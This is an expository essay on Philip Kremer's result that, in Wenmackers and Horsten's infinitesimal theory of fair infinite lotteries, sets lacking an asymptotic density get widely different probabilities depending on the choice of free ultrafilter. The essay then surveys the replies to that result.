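# Philip Kremer on the Indeterminacy of Fair Infinite Lotteries

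## Fair lotteries on the natural numbers and infinitesimal probabilities

A fair infinite lottery draws exactly one winner from the tickets 1, 2, 3, ..., with every ticket equally likely to win. Nobody could run one, but the idea appears in several fields. Number theorists ask how likely a "random" whole number is to be even. Some cosmologists want to give equal weight to each of infinitely many pocket universes, and *Uniform probability in cosmology* (Wenmackers 2023) traces this case back to the same puzzle. Philosophers call the lottery de Finetti's lottery, after the probabilist Bruno de Finetti, or God's lottery, after a 1989 paper by Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong in which God draws the number and the prize is eternal salvation.

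Standard probability theory does not allow a fair lottery on the natural numbers. In *Fair infinite lotteries*, Wenmackers and Horsten (2010) proposed a theory that does, using infinitely small probabilities. Philip Kremer's four-page paper *Indeterminacy of Fair Infinite Lotteries* (2014) concerns a free choice within that theory.

### Why the standard theory has no fair infinite lottery

In the axioms Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, probabilities are non-negative real numbers, and the probability that some outcome occurs is 1. The axioms also include countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity is the same rule for finitely many events.

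If every ticket has the same probability p, then p cannot be a real number. If p is positive, say one in a million, then a million and one tickets already have a joint probability above 1. If p is zero, the probabilities of all the tickets sum to zero, although some ticket is certain to win.

This argument needs only finite additivity to rule out a positive p, but it needs countable additivity to rule out p = 0. There are therefore two natural ways to avoid its conclusion. One is to keep p = 0 and drop countable additivity, as de Finetti did. The other is to find a positive p so small that no finite sum of copies of it reaches 1. No real number has this property, so Wenmackers and Horsten looked among other numbers.

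The standard axioms allow a lottery on the natural numbers, but not a fair one. Tickets 1, 2 and 3 might have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on, in which case the first ten tickets hold more than 99.9 per cent of the total. Every countably additive assignment is lopsided in this way. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha 2004) quotes de Finetti, who found it strange that a purely formal axiom should force anyone to put "practically the entire probability" on some finite set of tickets.

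### Four intuitions that cannot all survive

Wenmackers and Horsten list four things that people expect of a lottery:

- FAIR: every ticket has the same probability.
- ALL: every set of tickets has a probability.
- SUM: the probability of a set comes from adding up the probabilities of its tickets.
- LABEL: it makes no difference which number is on which ticket.

A lottery with 90 tickets satisfies all four, since a set of k tickets has probability k/90. With infinitely many tickets, at least one of the four must be given up. Wenmackers and Horsten will not give up FAIR, which they regard as part of what "lottery" means.

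An argument in Norton's *The Infinite Lottery* raises a more serious problem for LABEL. Split the tickets into three sets: 1, 4, 7, ...; 2, 5, 8, ...; and 3, 6, 9, .... Swapping labels between any two of these sets turns one into the other, so by LABEL all three have the same probability, which must be 1/3. But we can also swap labels between the third set and the other two combined, exchanging 1 with 3, 2 with 6, 4 with 9, 5 with 12, and so on. By LABEL, the first two sets together are then as likely as the third alone, so 2/3 = 1/3. The second swap would fail in a finite lottery because the third set would run out of tickets halfway through.

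The argument uses only finite additivity, so anyone who wants fair, finitely additive probabilities for these sets must give up LABEL. Norton instead keeps LABEL and drops finite additivity. On his notion of chance, every infinite set with an infinite complement is equally likely, so the multiples of ten have the same chance as all the other numbers put together. This notion is consistent but is no longer a theory of probability, and we cannot use it to say that an even number is likelier than a multiple of ten.

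### De Finetti's zeros and asymptotic density

De Finetti's own solution assigns probability 0 to each ticket and probability 1 to the set of all tickets, and it requires only finite additivity. It keeps FAIR and ALL, but only the finite part of SUM.

The obvious objection is that each ticket now has the same probability as an impossible event. Bartha adds that someone who considers zero the fair price of every ticket should be willing to give each one away, promising a dollar if it wins. An opponent who accepts all the tickets is then certain to collect a dollar. According to Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, de Finetti replied that only finite collections of bets count as a test of consistency, and no finite collection of these bets guarantees a loss.

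Howson thinks a different problem, which the mathematician Lester Dubins pointed out to de Finetti, is harder to dismiss. A fair coin is tossed out of sight. If it lands heads, a fair infinite lottery produces a number; if it lands tails, the number comes from the lopsided lottery with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Whatever number appears, it had probability zero given heads and a positive probability given tails, so Bayes's theorem makes tails certain. An observer who gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the draw therefore knows that any result will reduce it to zero. De Finetti said that such surprises look paradoxical only until one is used to them. Howson calls this disingenuous and proposes that if each of infinitely many statements has probability 1, so does their conjunction. This rule forbids de Finetti's lottery, in which "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and the rest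 each have probability 1 but cannot all be true.

Assigning each single ticket probability 0 also leaves open what probabilities the infinite sets should get. For many of them, the standard answer from number theory is asymptotic density. The asymptotic density of a set A is the limit, if it exists, of the fraction of the numbers 1 to n that lie in A as n grows. The even numbers have density 1/2 and the multiples of 4 have density 1/4. Every finite set has density 0, but so do some infinite sets, such as the primes and the perfect squares.

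Many sets have no density. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* gives the example of the set of numbers with an odd number of digits. Its share of the numbers up to n is 1 at n = 9, about 0.09 at n = 99, about 0.91 at n = 999 and about 0.09 again at n = 9,999, and it keeps oscillating. The sets that do have a density are not closed under intersection. For example, the odd numbers have density 1/2, and so do the numbers n for which n plus its number of digits is even, but the intersection of the two sets has no density. So asymptotic density fails ALL, and the sets it covers do not even form a proper domain for a probability function. Mathematicians can extend it to every set using generalised limits known as Banach limits. The extension is one of de Finetti's finitely additive functions and gives each single ticket probability zero, but it is not unique.

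Density also depends on the order of the tickets. Norton lists the numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ..., with two odd numbers for each even one. In that order, the proportion of even numbers among the first n tends to 1/3 as n grows.

| Approach | FAIR | ALL | SUM | LABEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | no | yes | yes | no |
| Asymptotic density | yes | no | finite sums only | no |
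| De Finetti | yes | yes | finite sums only | no |
| Norton | yes | yes, but not as numbers that add up | no | yes |
| Wenmackers and Horsten | yes | yes | finite sums and a new kind of infinite sum | no |

### From running shares to a single number

An infinitesimal is a nonzero number whose absolute value is less than 1/n for every natural number n. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2013) prove in *Non-Archimedean Probability* that a fair lottery on the natural numbers needs infinitesimals if each ticket is to have a positive probability. If the probability of each ticket were larger than some 1/n, the total probability of n tickets would exceed 1. De Finetti dismissed infinitesimal probabilities as "a useless complication of language". Since Abraham Robinson put infinitesimals on a rigorous footing in the 1960s, their consistency has not been in doubt.

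The construction of Wenmackers and Horsten starts from the same material as asymptotic density. Take the multiples of 3.

1. Write the set as a string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 wherever the number belongs to it: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ....
2. Count the 1s so far: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, ....
3. Divide the nth count by n. This gives the running shares: 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 2/6, ....
4. Instead of taking a limit, treat the whole sequence of running shares as one number.

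(Wenmackers and Horsten turn the counts into an infinite whole number first and divide afterwards. The result is the same.)

In the fourth step, adding and multiplying sequences position by position does not yet give a satisfactory number system. The product of 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and 1, 0, 1, 0, ... is zero everywhere, though neither factor is zero, and neither factor is larger than the other. A free ultrafilter fixes both problems by supplying a rule about which positions matter.

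A free ultrafilter U is a collection of sets of natural numbers, which we call "large". For every set of natural numbers, either the set or its complement is large, but not both. The overlap of two large sets is large, and so is any set that includes a large set. No finite set is large. Two sequences of fractions represent the same hyperrational number if they agree on a large set of positions. One hyperrational number is smaller than another if its sequence is smaller on a large set of positions.

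The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has 0 at the odd positions and 1 at the even ones, and exactly one of these two sets of positions is in U. If the odd positions are in U, the sequence agrees with 0, 0, 0, ... on a set in U and so equals 0. If the even positions are in U, it equals 1. It never equals 1/2, the value averaging would give. A sequence alternating between 1/4 and 3/4 likewise equals exactly one of these values, and the definition of a free ultrafilter does not determine which. More generally, a sequence that takes only finitely many values equals exactly one of them, because whenever the positions are divided into finitely many non-overlapping sets, exactly one of those sets is in U.

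U must also be free, meaning that it contains no finite sets. Otherwise, U could be the collection of all sets that contain the number 17. Every sequence would then equal its 17th term, and the infinite lottery would become a lottery with 17 tickets.

Given the free ultrafilter U, let P_U(A) be the hyperrational number that the sequence of running shares of A represents. Let α be the number that the sequence 1, 2, 3, ... represents. It is infinite because, for any natural number n, all but finitely many terms of the sequence exceed n, and the finitely many exceptions do not affect the comparison. Its inverse 1/α, represented by the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., is infinitesimal.

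The running share of ticket k at position n is 0 if n < k and 1/n if n ≥ k. This sequence differs from 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... in only finitely many places, so ticket k has probability 1/α. This holds for every k, so FAIR is satisfied.

**All tickets but one.** From position k on, the running share is (n − 1)/n, so the probability is 1 − 1/α.

Among the numbers 1 to n there are (n − r)/m multiples of m, where r is the remainder when n is divided by m. Their share of these numbers is therefore 1/m − r/(mn). The m possible remainders split the values of n into m sets, exactly one of which is in U. If r is the remainder for that set, the probability of a multiple of m is 1/m − r/(mα). For the even numbers, this is either 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α). In the second case, the odd numbers are more probable by an infinitesimal 1/α, which Wenmackers and Horsten do not find strange, since ticket 1 comes before ticket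 2.

Each finite hyperrational number is infinitely close to exactly one real number, its standard part. The standard part of 1/α is 0, and that of 1/m − r/(mα) is 1/m. More generally, if a set has an asymptotic density, the standard part of its probability under P_U is that density. This is because a running share that converges to a limit is within any given positive distance of it at all but finitely many positions, and such a set of positions is always large. Rounding each value of P_U to its standard part gives back a finitely additive function of de Finetti's kind.

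### What the construction gains and gives up

Every set has running shares, so every set has a probability, including the set of numbers with an odd number of digits. P_U is also regular, meaning that every possible event has a probability above zero. If a set contains ticket k, its running share is at least 1/n at every position n from k on, so its probability is at least 1/α. By the same reasoning, adding one ticket to a set raises its probability. P_U therefore gives the perfect squares a higher probability than the number 4 alone, although asymptotic density gives both 0.

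Regularity makes Howson's rule less troubling, since "ticket 1 loses" now has probability 1 − 1/α instead of 1. It helps much less with Dubins's coin. After the draw, heads has an infinitesimal probability instead of de Finetti's zero, and the observer can still foresee that this probability will fall from 1/2 to almost zero.

Infinitesimal probabilities help with SUM, though infinite additivity requires a different kind of sum. Finite additivity holds because running shares add up position by position. The single-ticket probabilities have no ordinary infinite sum, because the partial sums 1/α, 2/α, 3/α, ... have no least upper bound. If b is an upper bound, so is the smaller number b − 1/α. Wenmackers and Horsten instead start from the fact that in a lottery with n tickets, n terms of 1/n add up to 1. Because this is true at every position n, it carries over to the hyperrational numbers,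 where α terms of 1/α add up to 1. They prove a rule of this kind for any infinite list of sets that do not overlap. De Finetti's zeros then look like infinitesimals rounded down to zero, and the amounts lost in rounding add up to the whole probability.

This may no longer be the original intuition. The new sum runs over 1, 2, 3, ... and then through infinite numbers up to α, but no ticket in the lottery has an infinite number. Wenmackers and Horsten acknowledge that the sum is much longer than one would naively expect. They take this as a discovery about infinite lotteries, but a reader who accepts SUM in its plain form may see the new sum as a substitute for it.

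Wenmackers and Horsten's theory clearly gives up LABEL. Relabelling finitely many tickets changes nothing, because the running shares stay the same from some position on. Relabelling infinitely many can change a lot, as Norton's reordering of the even numbers illustrates. Wenmackers and Horsten admit to some discomfort about this, but they would rather give up LABEL than the laws of probability. The thirds argument supports them to the extent that de Finetti's theory gives up LABEL too, so the loss is not specific to infinitesimals.

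The usual proof that a free ultrafilter such as U exists relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once without any rule for making them. Nobody can write down an example, and Wenmackers notes in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* that this is provable. Wenmackers and Horsten reply that extending asymptotic density to all sets needs the same sort of non-constructive assumption, so anyone who objects to infinitesimal probabilities on this ground must also give up de Finetti's version. That seems right, but the axiom also does not single out one free ultrafilter. There are uncountably many, and different ones give different functions P_U.

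## Kremer's result: how far the probability of one set can vary

Wenmackers and Horsten anticipated an objection to the free choice of U. The philosopher Adam Elga had remarked that infinitesimal methods often give too many solutions and no reason to prefer any one of them. In section 6.2 of their paper, Wenmackers and Horsten reply that a different free ultrafilter gives a probability function "with the same standard part but infinitesimal differences". If so, the choice hardly matters, because any difference it makes is smaller than one in a billion, or one in any other positive whole number.

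Their example is the odd and even numbers, which are equally probable if the set of even positions is in U and differ in probability by 1/α if the set of odd positions is. Wenmackers and Horsten point out that the probabilities round to 1/2, the long-run frequency, in both cases, so the frequency is no reason to prefer the first answer.

The claim is true of these two sets, but both have an asymptotic density. Philip Kremer's paper is about sets that have none. In the abstract, Kremer claims only that there is much more indeterminacy than Wenmackers and Horsten acknowledged, because the probabilities of some sets are far more indeterminate than those of the odd and even numbers. He does not reject infinitesimal probabilities or find a fault in the construction of P_U.

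### A set that ranges from one third to two thirds

Let K be the set 1, 4–7, 16–31, 64–127, .... Each block starts at a power of 4 and stops just before twice that power. (These are the numbers with an odd number of binary digits, so K is a relative of the set of numbers with an odd number of decimal digits.)

The running share of K rises through each block and falls through each gap. At n = 31, the end of a block, it is 21/31, or about 0.68. K has no members from 32 to 63, so the share falls to 21/63, or 1/3, at n = 63. It is 85/127, or about 0.67, at n = 127 and 85/255, or 1/3, at n = 255. In general, the share is 1/3 at the end of every gap and 2/3 + 1/(3n) at the end of every block.

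Suppose that U contains the set of positions 3, 15, 63, 255, .... The running share of K is 1/3 at each of these positions, so P_U(K) = 1/3. If U instead contains the set of positions 1, 7, 31, 127, ..., then P_U(K) = 2/3 + 1/(3α). All the positions in both sets are odd, so the two kinds of ultrafilter settle the odd and even case in the same way, but the probabilities they give K differ by about a third. Under the first kind, the winning ticket is twice as likely to lie outside K as inside it, while under the second it is about twice as likely to lie inside.

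The safest way to compare the two probabilities is by their standard parts, which are ordinary real numbers. Hyperrational numbers built from different ultrafilters belong to different number systems, each with its own α, so it is not obvious what subtracting one probability from the other would mean. The standard parts here, 1/3 and 2/3, are not infinitely close.

The example comes from Timber Kerkvliet, whose priority Kremer records in a note. In September 2012 Wenmackers received a draft of Kerkvliet's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, in which he observed that the standard part of P_U depends on U. He added the set K and its range from 1/3 to 2/3 in the final version, dated June 2013. Kremer learned of the thesis from Wenmackers, so he and Kerkvliet seem to have worked independently. Kremer calls Kerkvliet's result very close to Theorem 1 of the 2014 paper but slightly weaker,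 and thanks an anonymous referee for a construction that greatly improved on the original one. Kerkvliet's main goal was to find a non-arbitrary alternative, not to expose the arbitrariness, and Kerkvliet and Meester propose such an alternative in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014).

### Why every value in between is possible

The proof below is a reconstruction from standard facts about ultrafilters and need not follow Kremer's own.

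The running share of a set A may keep coming arbitrarily close to a number, however far out we go. Call the smallest such number the lower limit of the share and the largest its upper limit. For K these are 1/3 and 2/3. The claim is that for every real number r from the lower limit to the upper limit, there is a free ultrafilter U for which P_U(A) has standard part r.

If c of the numbers 1 to n lie in A, the running share is c/n and the next share is either c/(n + 1) or (c + 1)/(n + 1), so the share changes by at most 1/(n + 1). Suppose that r lies strictly between the lower and upper limits of the running share. The share is then below r infinitely often and above r infinitely often, so it crosses r infinitely often. If it has just crossed at position n, it is within 1/n of r. The share therefore converges to r along the infinite set S of positions just after a crossing. (If r is itself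 the lower or upper limit, a suitable S exists by definition.) Schirokauer and Kadane, in *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers*, use this crossing argument to prove that the limit points of the running share always fill a closed interval.

We now need a free ultrafilter that contains S. Take all the sets that include all but finitely many members of S. The intersection of any two such sets is also in this collection, as is any set that includes one of them, and none of them is finite. The collection would be a free ultrafilter except that, for many sets, it contains neither the set nor its complement. The axiom of choice guarantees that we can extend it to a free ultrafilter U, which contains exactly one of the two in every case.

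Since the running share of A converges to r along S, and S is in U, the standard part of P_U(A) is r. Similarly, if a set has a density, the standard part of its probability is that density.

The standard part of P_U(A) cannot lie outside the two limits. From some position on, the share is never more than one in a million below the lower limit or above the upper limit, and every free ultrafilter contains the set of all positions from there on. The possible standard parts are therefore exactly the numbers from the lower limit to the upper limit.

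All free ultrafilters therefore agree on the standard part if and only if the two limits are equal, that is, when A has an asymptotic density. Wenmackers and Horsten's claim is true of exactly those sets that have a density.

None of this mathematics was new. In *Range of density measures*, Sleziak and Ziman (2013) describe as basic and easy to show the general fact that a sequence converges to a limit if and only if every free ultrafilter gives it that limit. One of their examples is K shifted along by one. Kremer and Kerkvliet's contribution was to apply this mathematics to Wenmackers and Horsten's lottery.

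### A set whose probability can be almost anything

The range for K is 1/3 wide because each block and each gap is about as long as everything before it. Blocks and gaps that are longer relative to what comes before them widen the range. For example, the range for the numbers with an odd number of decimal digits runs from 1/11 to 10/11.

A set defined with factorials gives the widest possible range. Let T contain the numbers from (2k)! to (2k + 1)! − 1 for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., that is, 2–5, 24–119, 720–5,039 and so on. The block that starts at (2k)! contains 2k × (2k)! numbers, so the running share of T is at least 2k/(2k + 1) when the block ends. The next gap runs to (2k + 2)! − 1. At most (2k + 1)! − 1 numbers belong to T by then, so the share is below 1/(2k + 2). The share is 100/119, or 0.84, at n = 119, 0.14 at n = 719, 0.88 at n = 5,039 and 0.11 at n = 40,319. As k grows, the two bounds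 approach 1 and 0, so the upper limit of the share is 1 and the lower limit is 0.

By the result just proved, the probability of T can have any standard part from 0 to 1, depending on the choice of free ultrafilter. The probability that the winning ticket is in T can therefore be infinitely close to 0 or 1, though regularity rules out those exact values.

### Where the original argument went wrong

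Wenmackers and Horsten argue that the standard part is always the same. They offer a proof that the standard part of P_U(A) equals P_ad(A) (equation 30 of their 2010 paper), where P_ad is a generalised density, an extension of asymptotic density to all sets of natural numbers. They add in a footnote that the equation holds for every free ultrafilter. If P_ad is a single function, then all the functions P_U round to the same values.

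The slip seems to lie in treating P_ad as a single function. To define it, Wenmackers and Horsten extend the sequence of running shares to infinite positions, take a weighted average of the shares over a stretch of those positions, and round the result to a real number. Under their definition, a value counts as the set's probability if this procedure yields it "for some" choice of stretch and weights. The choice doesn't matter when the running share converges, because the share is then infinitely close to its limit at every infinite position. For K, however, the value depends heavily on the choice. If N is an infinite whole number, putting all the weight on position 4^N − 1 gives 1/3, putting it all on position 2·4^N − 1 gives 2/3, and splitting it equally between the two gives 1/2.

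The proof of equation 30 puts all the weight on position α, where the share is P_U(A) itself. This shows that each P_U rounds to some generalised density, but not that they all round to the same one. Since α depends on U, there was no reason to expect that they would. The examples given with the equation could not have revealed the problem, because the sets they use (a single ticket, all tickets but one, and the numbers with a given remainder) all have densities.

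Later statements are more careful. Benci and colleagues say that the standard part of their probability coincides with the asymptotic limit "when it exists". Wenmackers grants that neither de Finetti's functions nor the infinitesimal ones are unique, and that "finite differences occur for the same sets".

If we consider only those of de Finetti's functions that extend asymptotic density, the sets are the same but the size of the differences is not. A subset of K has no members in the gaps of K, so its running share roughly halves between the start and the end of every gap. If the subset has a density, this share must converge, and it can converge only to 0. Every subset of K with a density therefore has density 0, and the same reasoning applies to subsets of K's complement. Sleziak and Ziman prove that a finitely additive extension of density can give a set any value from the highest density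 among its subsets to the lowest density among the sets that include it. K can therefore have any value from 0 to 1. Schirokauer and Kadane have a similar set, whose running share stays between limits of 1/2 and 2/3 while the extensions give it values ranging from 0 to 1.

Some of the extra values for K come from giving larger numbers more weight. If each number n counts n times, K's share of the total weight oscillates between limits of 1/5 and 4/5. This weighting still agrees with asymptotic density for every set that has one, and still gives each single ticket probability 0. So the infinitesimal theory leaves K's probability less indeterminate than finite additivity and density together do. This counts in its favour, though its range of 1/3 is still far from infinitesimal.

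### Making α divisible by every number

Wenmackers and Horsten mention that we can reduce the indeterminacy by requiring U to contain the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, which makes α divisible by every natural number. The odd and the even numbers then both have probability exactly 1/2. Wenmackers and Horsten saw no convincing reason to impose such a condition, but we can still ask whether it would have made the probability of K less indeterminate.

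Requiring the ultrafilter to contain the multiples of every positive integer d would not narrow the range. Let r be a number between 1/3 and 2/3, and consider the positions at which the running share of K has just crossed r. For each m, we pick one of these positions, n, larger than m·m!, and move up from it to the nearest multiple of m!. This takes fewer than m! steps, each of which changes the share by less than 1/n, so the total change is less than 1/m. The shares at the new positions, one for each m, therefore still converge to r. For any d, all but finitely many of these positions are multiples of d. A free ultrafilter that contains the set of new positions therefore contains the multiples of every d, and it gives K a probability with standard part r. The same argument works for any set, so the condition never narrows the range of standard parts, although it does remove infinitesimal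 differences between sets such as the odd and even numbers.

Benci and colleagues describe a stronger condition, under which only the positions 1!, 2!, 3!, ... count. In the present terms, the set of factorials must be in U. The running shares at these positions show how K and T fare:

| Position | Share of K | Share of T |
|---|---|---|
| 5! | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 6! | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 7! | 0.46 | 0.88 |
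| 8! | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 9! | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 10! | 0.39 | 0.09 |

T's share tends to 1 along the factorials of odd numbers (3!, 5!, 7!, ...) and to 0 along the factorials of even numbers. Exactly one of these two sets is in U, so under this condition the standard part of T's probability must be 0 or 1. The condition does not determine which, so both extremes remain possible.

At the factorials, the share of K still comes close to every value from 1/3 to 2/3 infinitely often. For large n, the share depends almost entirely on the relative position of n between one power of 4 and the next. Just after m passes a large power of 4, each new factor of m! is that power times a number barely above 1. Multiplying by the power of 4 leaves the relative position of m! unchanged, and multiplying by the other number moves it up slightly. These small moves accumulate until m! has come close to every position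 between one power of 4 and the next.

### Conditional probabilities

The original claim is true for the unconditional probabilities of sets that have a density, but it fails for conditional probabilities, even with these sets.

The probability of A given B is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of B, so it is undefined when B has probability 0. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, count being able to condition on events of infinitesimal probability as an advantage of regularity. The powers of 2 are such an event. Only nine of them lie between 2 and 1,000, inclusive, and only nineteen between 2 and a million, so their density is 0 and their probability is infinitesimal whatever U is.

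Suppose we learn that the winning number is a power of 2, say 2^k with k at least 1, and want to know how likely it is that k lies in K. Among the numbers 1 to n, these powers are 2^1, 2^2, ..., 2^j, where 2^j is the largest that does not exceed n. The fraction of them with an exponent in K is the fraction of the numbers 1 to j that lie in K, which is the running share of K at position j. As n grows, this fraction goes through the same swings as before, but far more slowly. The conditional probability can have any standard part from 1/3 to 2/3, depending on U.

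Yet the powers of 2 and the powers of 2 with an exponent in K both have probabilities infinitely close to 0 under every free ultrafilter. Each probability on its own fits Wenmackers and Horsten's claim. The finite difference appears only when we divide one probability by the other.

Fixing the probability of K does not fix the conditional probability either. At n = 255, the share of K is exactly 1/3. The powers of 2 up to 255 have exponents 1 to 7, five of which lie in K. At n = 4^16 − 1, the share of K is again 1/3, and 21 of the exponents 1 to 31 lie in K. A free ultrafilter that contains the set of positions 4^4 − 1, 4^16 − 1, 4^64 − 1, ... gives K a probability of 1/3, but given that a power of 2 has won, the probability that its exponent lies in K is infinitely close to 2/3.

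## Replies: keeping the whole family, narrowing it, or leaving some sets without a probability

Few replies to these finite differences mention Kremer. The fullest that does is in section 6.1 of *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (2018), where Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers accept the result. They grant that two of their probability functions can give a set probabilities that differ by as much as one minus an infinitesimal, and that the same happens in their general theory, which covers lotteries on any set of tickets. They do not think this counts against the theory. Other replies come from work on neighbouring problems. K (the numbers with an odd number of binary digits) and T (the set built from factorials) are good test cases for all these replies.

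### Keeping every ultrafilter

Kremer himself suggested a possible defence, that "maybe this indeterminacy is a feature, not a bug", since intuition gives no clear answer about the probability of such a set. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers develop this suggestion. They say that modelling a lottery requires a choice of a set of tickets, a weight for each ticket and an ultrafilter. The facts may settle the tickets and weights but cannot settle the ultrafilter, because we can only perform finitely many experiments. Even if one particular ultrafilter were realized in nature, nobody could find out which.

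They add that the standard theory contains an arbitrary choice of its own. When there are uncountably many outcomes, it usually has to leave some sets without a probability, and it is hard to believe that those sets have no tendency to occur. The two cases seem less alike than this comparison suggests, because the usual examples of sets without a probability depend on the axiom of choice and nobody can produce one by a simple rule, whereas anyone can check whether a number is in K by counting its binary digits.

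Their better argument answers the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's complaint that infinitesimal probabilities add structure arbitrarily. Following a suggestion by Alan Hájek, they propose using the whole family of functions P_U and taking seriously only what is true under all of them. Since the family contains a function for every free ultrafilter, nobody has to choose one.

A set of positions belongs to every free ultrafilter if and only if it leaves out at most finitely many positions. So a set A is more probable than a set B under every P_U if and only if, from some n on, more of the numbers 1 to n lie in A than in B. K is therefore more probable than the multiples of 4 under every P_U, a kind of comparison that Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers themselves point out. But K is more probable than the even numbers under only some P_U.

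Even T is comparable with some sets, such as the set of primes, which is less probable than T under every free ultrafilter. Just below 10!, where T's share is near one of its low points, T has 326,980 members and there are fewer than 260,000 primes. At later low points the primes fall further behind, because their share shrinks faster than T's. But T is more probable than the multiples of 1,000 under some free ultrafilters and not under others.

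This test uses neither ultrafilters nor infinitesimals, but the functions P_U show that all these comparisons are jointly compatible with additive probabilities, and they supply conditional probabilities. For K, however, the family gives only the range between the two limits of K's running share, which someone using only asymptotic density could also report. Keeping the whole family removes the arbitrariness but gives up much of the advantage of having a probability for every set.

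In *Uniform probability in cosmology*, Wenmackers calls the non-uniqueness unsurprising, because de Finetti's functions are not unique either. Whether this comparison excuses the non-uniqueness depends on how the probabilities are interpreted. De Finetti treated a probability as one person's degree of belief. On that view, two people can assign K different probabilities without either being wrong, so he had no reason to expect uniqueness. A defender of infinitesimal probabilities can take the same view, settle on 1/2 for K and keep only the ultrafilters that agree with that choice.

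This excuse does not work for objective chance. If there is a fact about how likely the lottery is to produce a number in K, a theory that does not give that probability is not excused because a rival theory does not give it either. Here Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers retreat to the position that the theory models conceivable situations, and that there is no reason to assume an infinite lottery has a single best model. This position is consistent, but it is much weaker than the original claim that the choice of U makes only infinitesimal differences.

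### Are K and T pathological?

Wenmackers takes a different approach in a footnote in *Uniform probability in cosmology*, where she suggests that the width of a set's range of probabilities measures how pathological the set is. She adds that pathological sets are unlikely to interest physicists much, because they go beyond what physicists can measure. If we apply this measure to the functions P_U, K scores 1/3 and T scores 1, the maximum.

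Neither set looks pathological in any other way. Both have one-line definitions. For example, a number n is in T if the largest m with m! ≤ n is even. The numbers whose first decimal digit is 1 have no density either. They make up 0.56 of the numbers up to 1,999 and 0.11 of those up to 9,999, and their share keeps oscillating between limits of 5/9 and 1/9. Statisticians often study first digits, because in many data sets about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 (Benford's law).

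The width also depends on the theory, since K's width rises to 1 if we allow every finitely additive extension of density. A set of width 0 can still have an indeterminate conditional probability. For example, the set of powers of 2 with an exponent in K has width 0, but its conditional probability given that a power of 2 has won is as indeterminate as the probability of K.

Perhaps sets like K and T are at least rare. Suppose we build a set by tossing a fair coin for each number and including the number if the coin lands heads. By the strong law of large numbers, the set has density 1/2 with probability 1. In this sense almost every set has a density, and all free ultrafilters agree on its probability up to an infinitesimal.

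Topologists have another notion of what is typical, due to René Baire, and it gives the opposite answer. Two players build an infinite string of 0s and 1s by taking turns to add any finite number of digits. A property is typical in Baire's sense if the second player can always force the finished string to have it. On the kth turn, the second player can add 1s until the running share of 1s exceeds 1 − 1/k, and then 0s until it drops below 1/k. Whatever the first player does, the running share of the finished set then has a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1, like T's. So most sets in Baire's sense are as badly behaved as possible, although a set chosen by coin tossing almost never is.

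Wenmackers may still be right about physicists. But Wenmackers and Horsten counted giving every set a probability as a merit of their theory, and that merit is small if the sets without a density do not matter.

### A stronger notion of fairness

Kerkvliet and Meester try to get a unique answer by requiring more of a fair lottery. They start from a fact about finite lotteries. If a fair lottery has 90 tickets and we learn that an even number has won, the 45 even tickets form a fair lottery of their own. Before we learn this, the probability that the winner is one of the first 15 even tickets is therefore 1/2 × 1/3.

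Kerkvliet and Meester carry this over to infinitely many tickets with a condition they call weak thinnability. Suppose a set C has a density, and its members are listed in order, with the kth kept only if k is in A. The probability of the set that remains must be the density of C times the probability of A. The condition is weak because C must have a density. The unrestricted rule holds only on relatively small collections of sets. They add two technical conditions. If, for every n, A has at least as many members as B among the first n numbers, then A must be at least as probable as B. And for every n, the set of tickets after the nth must have probability 1. It follows that the probabilities agree with asymptotic density.

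Weak thinnability implies that K has probability exactly 1/2, which we can check by hand. Thinning 2, 4, 6, ... by K leaves the doubles of the members of K. Doubling a number adds a 0 to the end of its binary form, so these are the even numbers with an even number of binary digits. Thinning 3, 5, 7, ... by K leaves the same doubles with one added to each, which are the odd numbers with an even number of binary digits. By weak thinnability, each of these two sets is half as probable as K. Together they make up the complement of K, so K and its complement are equally probable.

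No function P_U meets this standard, even after rounding. If P_U(K) is not infinitely close to 1/2, the argument above rules it out. If it is, P_U fails on the multiples of 3. Up to n = 1,365, for example, 683 numbers lie in K, almost exactly half, but thinning by K keeps 285 of the 455 multiples of 3, or 63 per cent. The share of K is close to 1/2 only near 4/3 or 8/3 times a power of 4. At large positions near 4/3 times a power of 4, thinning keeps about 5/8 of the multiples of 3, and near 8/3 times a power of 4 it keeps about 3/8. So no choice of U gives Kerkvliet and Meester's answer. P_U is in effect the share at a single infinite position, whereas weak thinnability averages over positions of different sizes.

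The averaging leads to logarithmic density, which gives each number n the weight 1/n and adds up the weights of a set's members instead of counting them. The numbers from one power of 2 up to the next have a total weight of about ln 2, however large the power is. K's blocks and gaps therefore have about the same weight, and K's share of the total tends to 1/2. Kerkvliet and Meester work through a similar set, with blocks that begin and end at powers of e, and also get 1/2. The numbers that begin with a 1 have a logarithmic density of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, the figure in Benford's law.

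Their main theorem requires slightly more than a logarithmic density. As D grows, a set's share of the weight between x and Dx must approach the same value at the same rate for every x. Every weakly thinnable probability defined for such a set gives it the same value, and no larger collection of sets has a weakly thinnable probability that is unique in this way.

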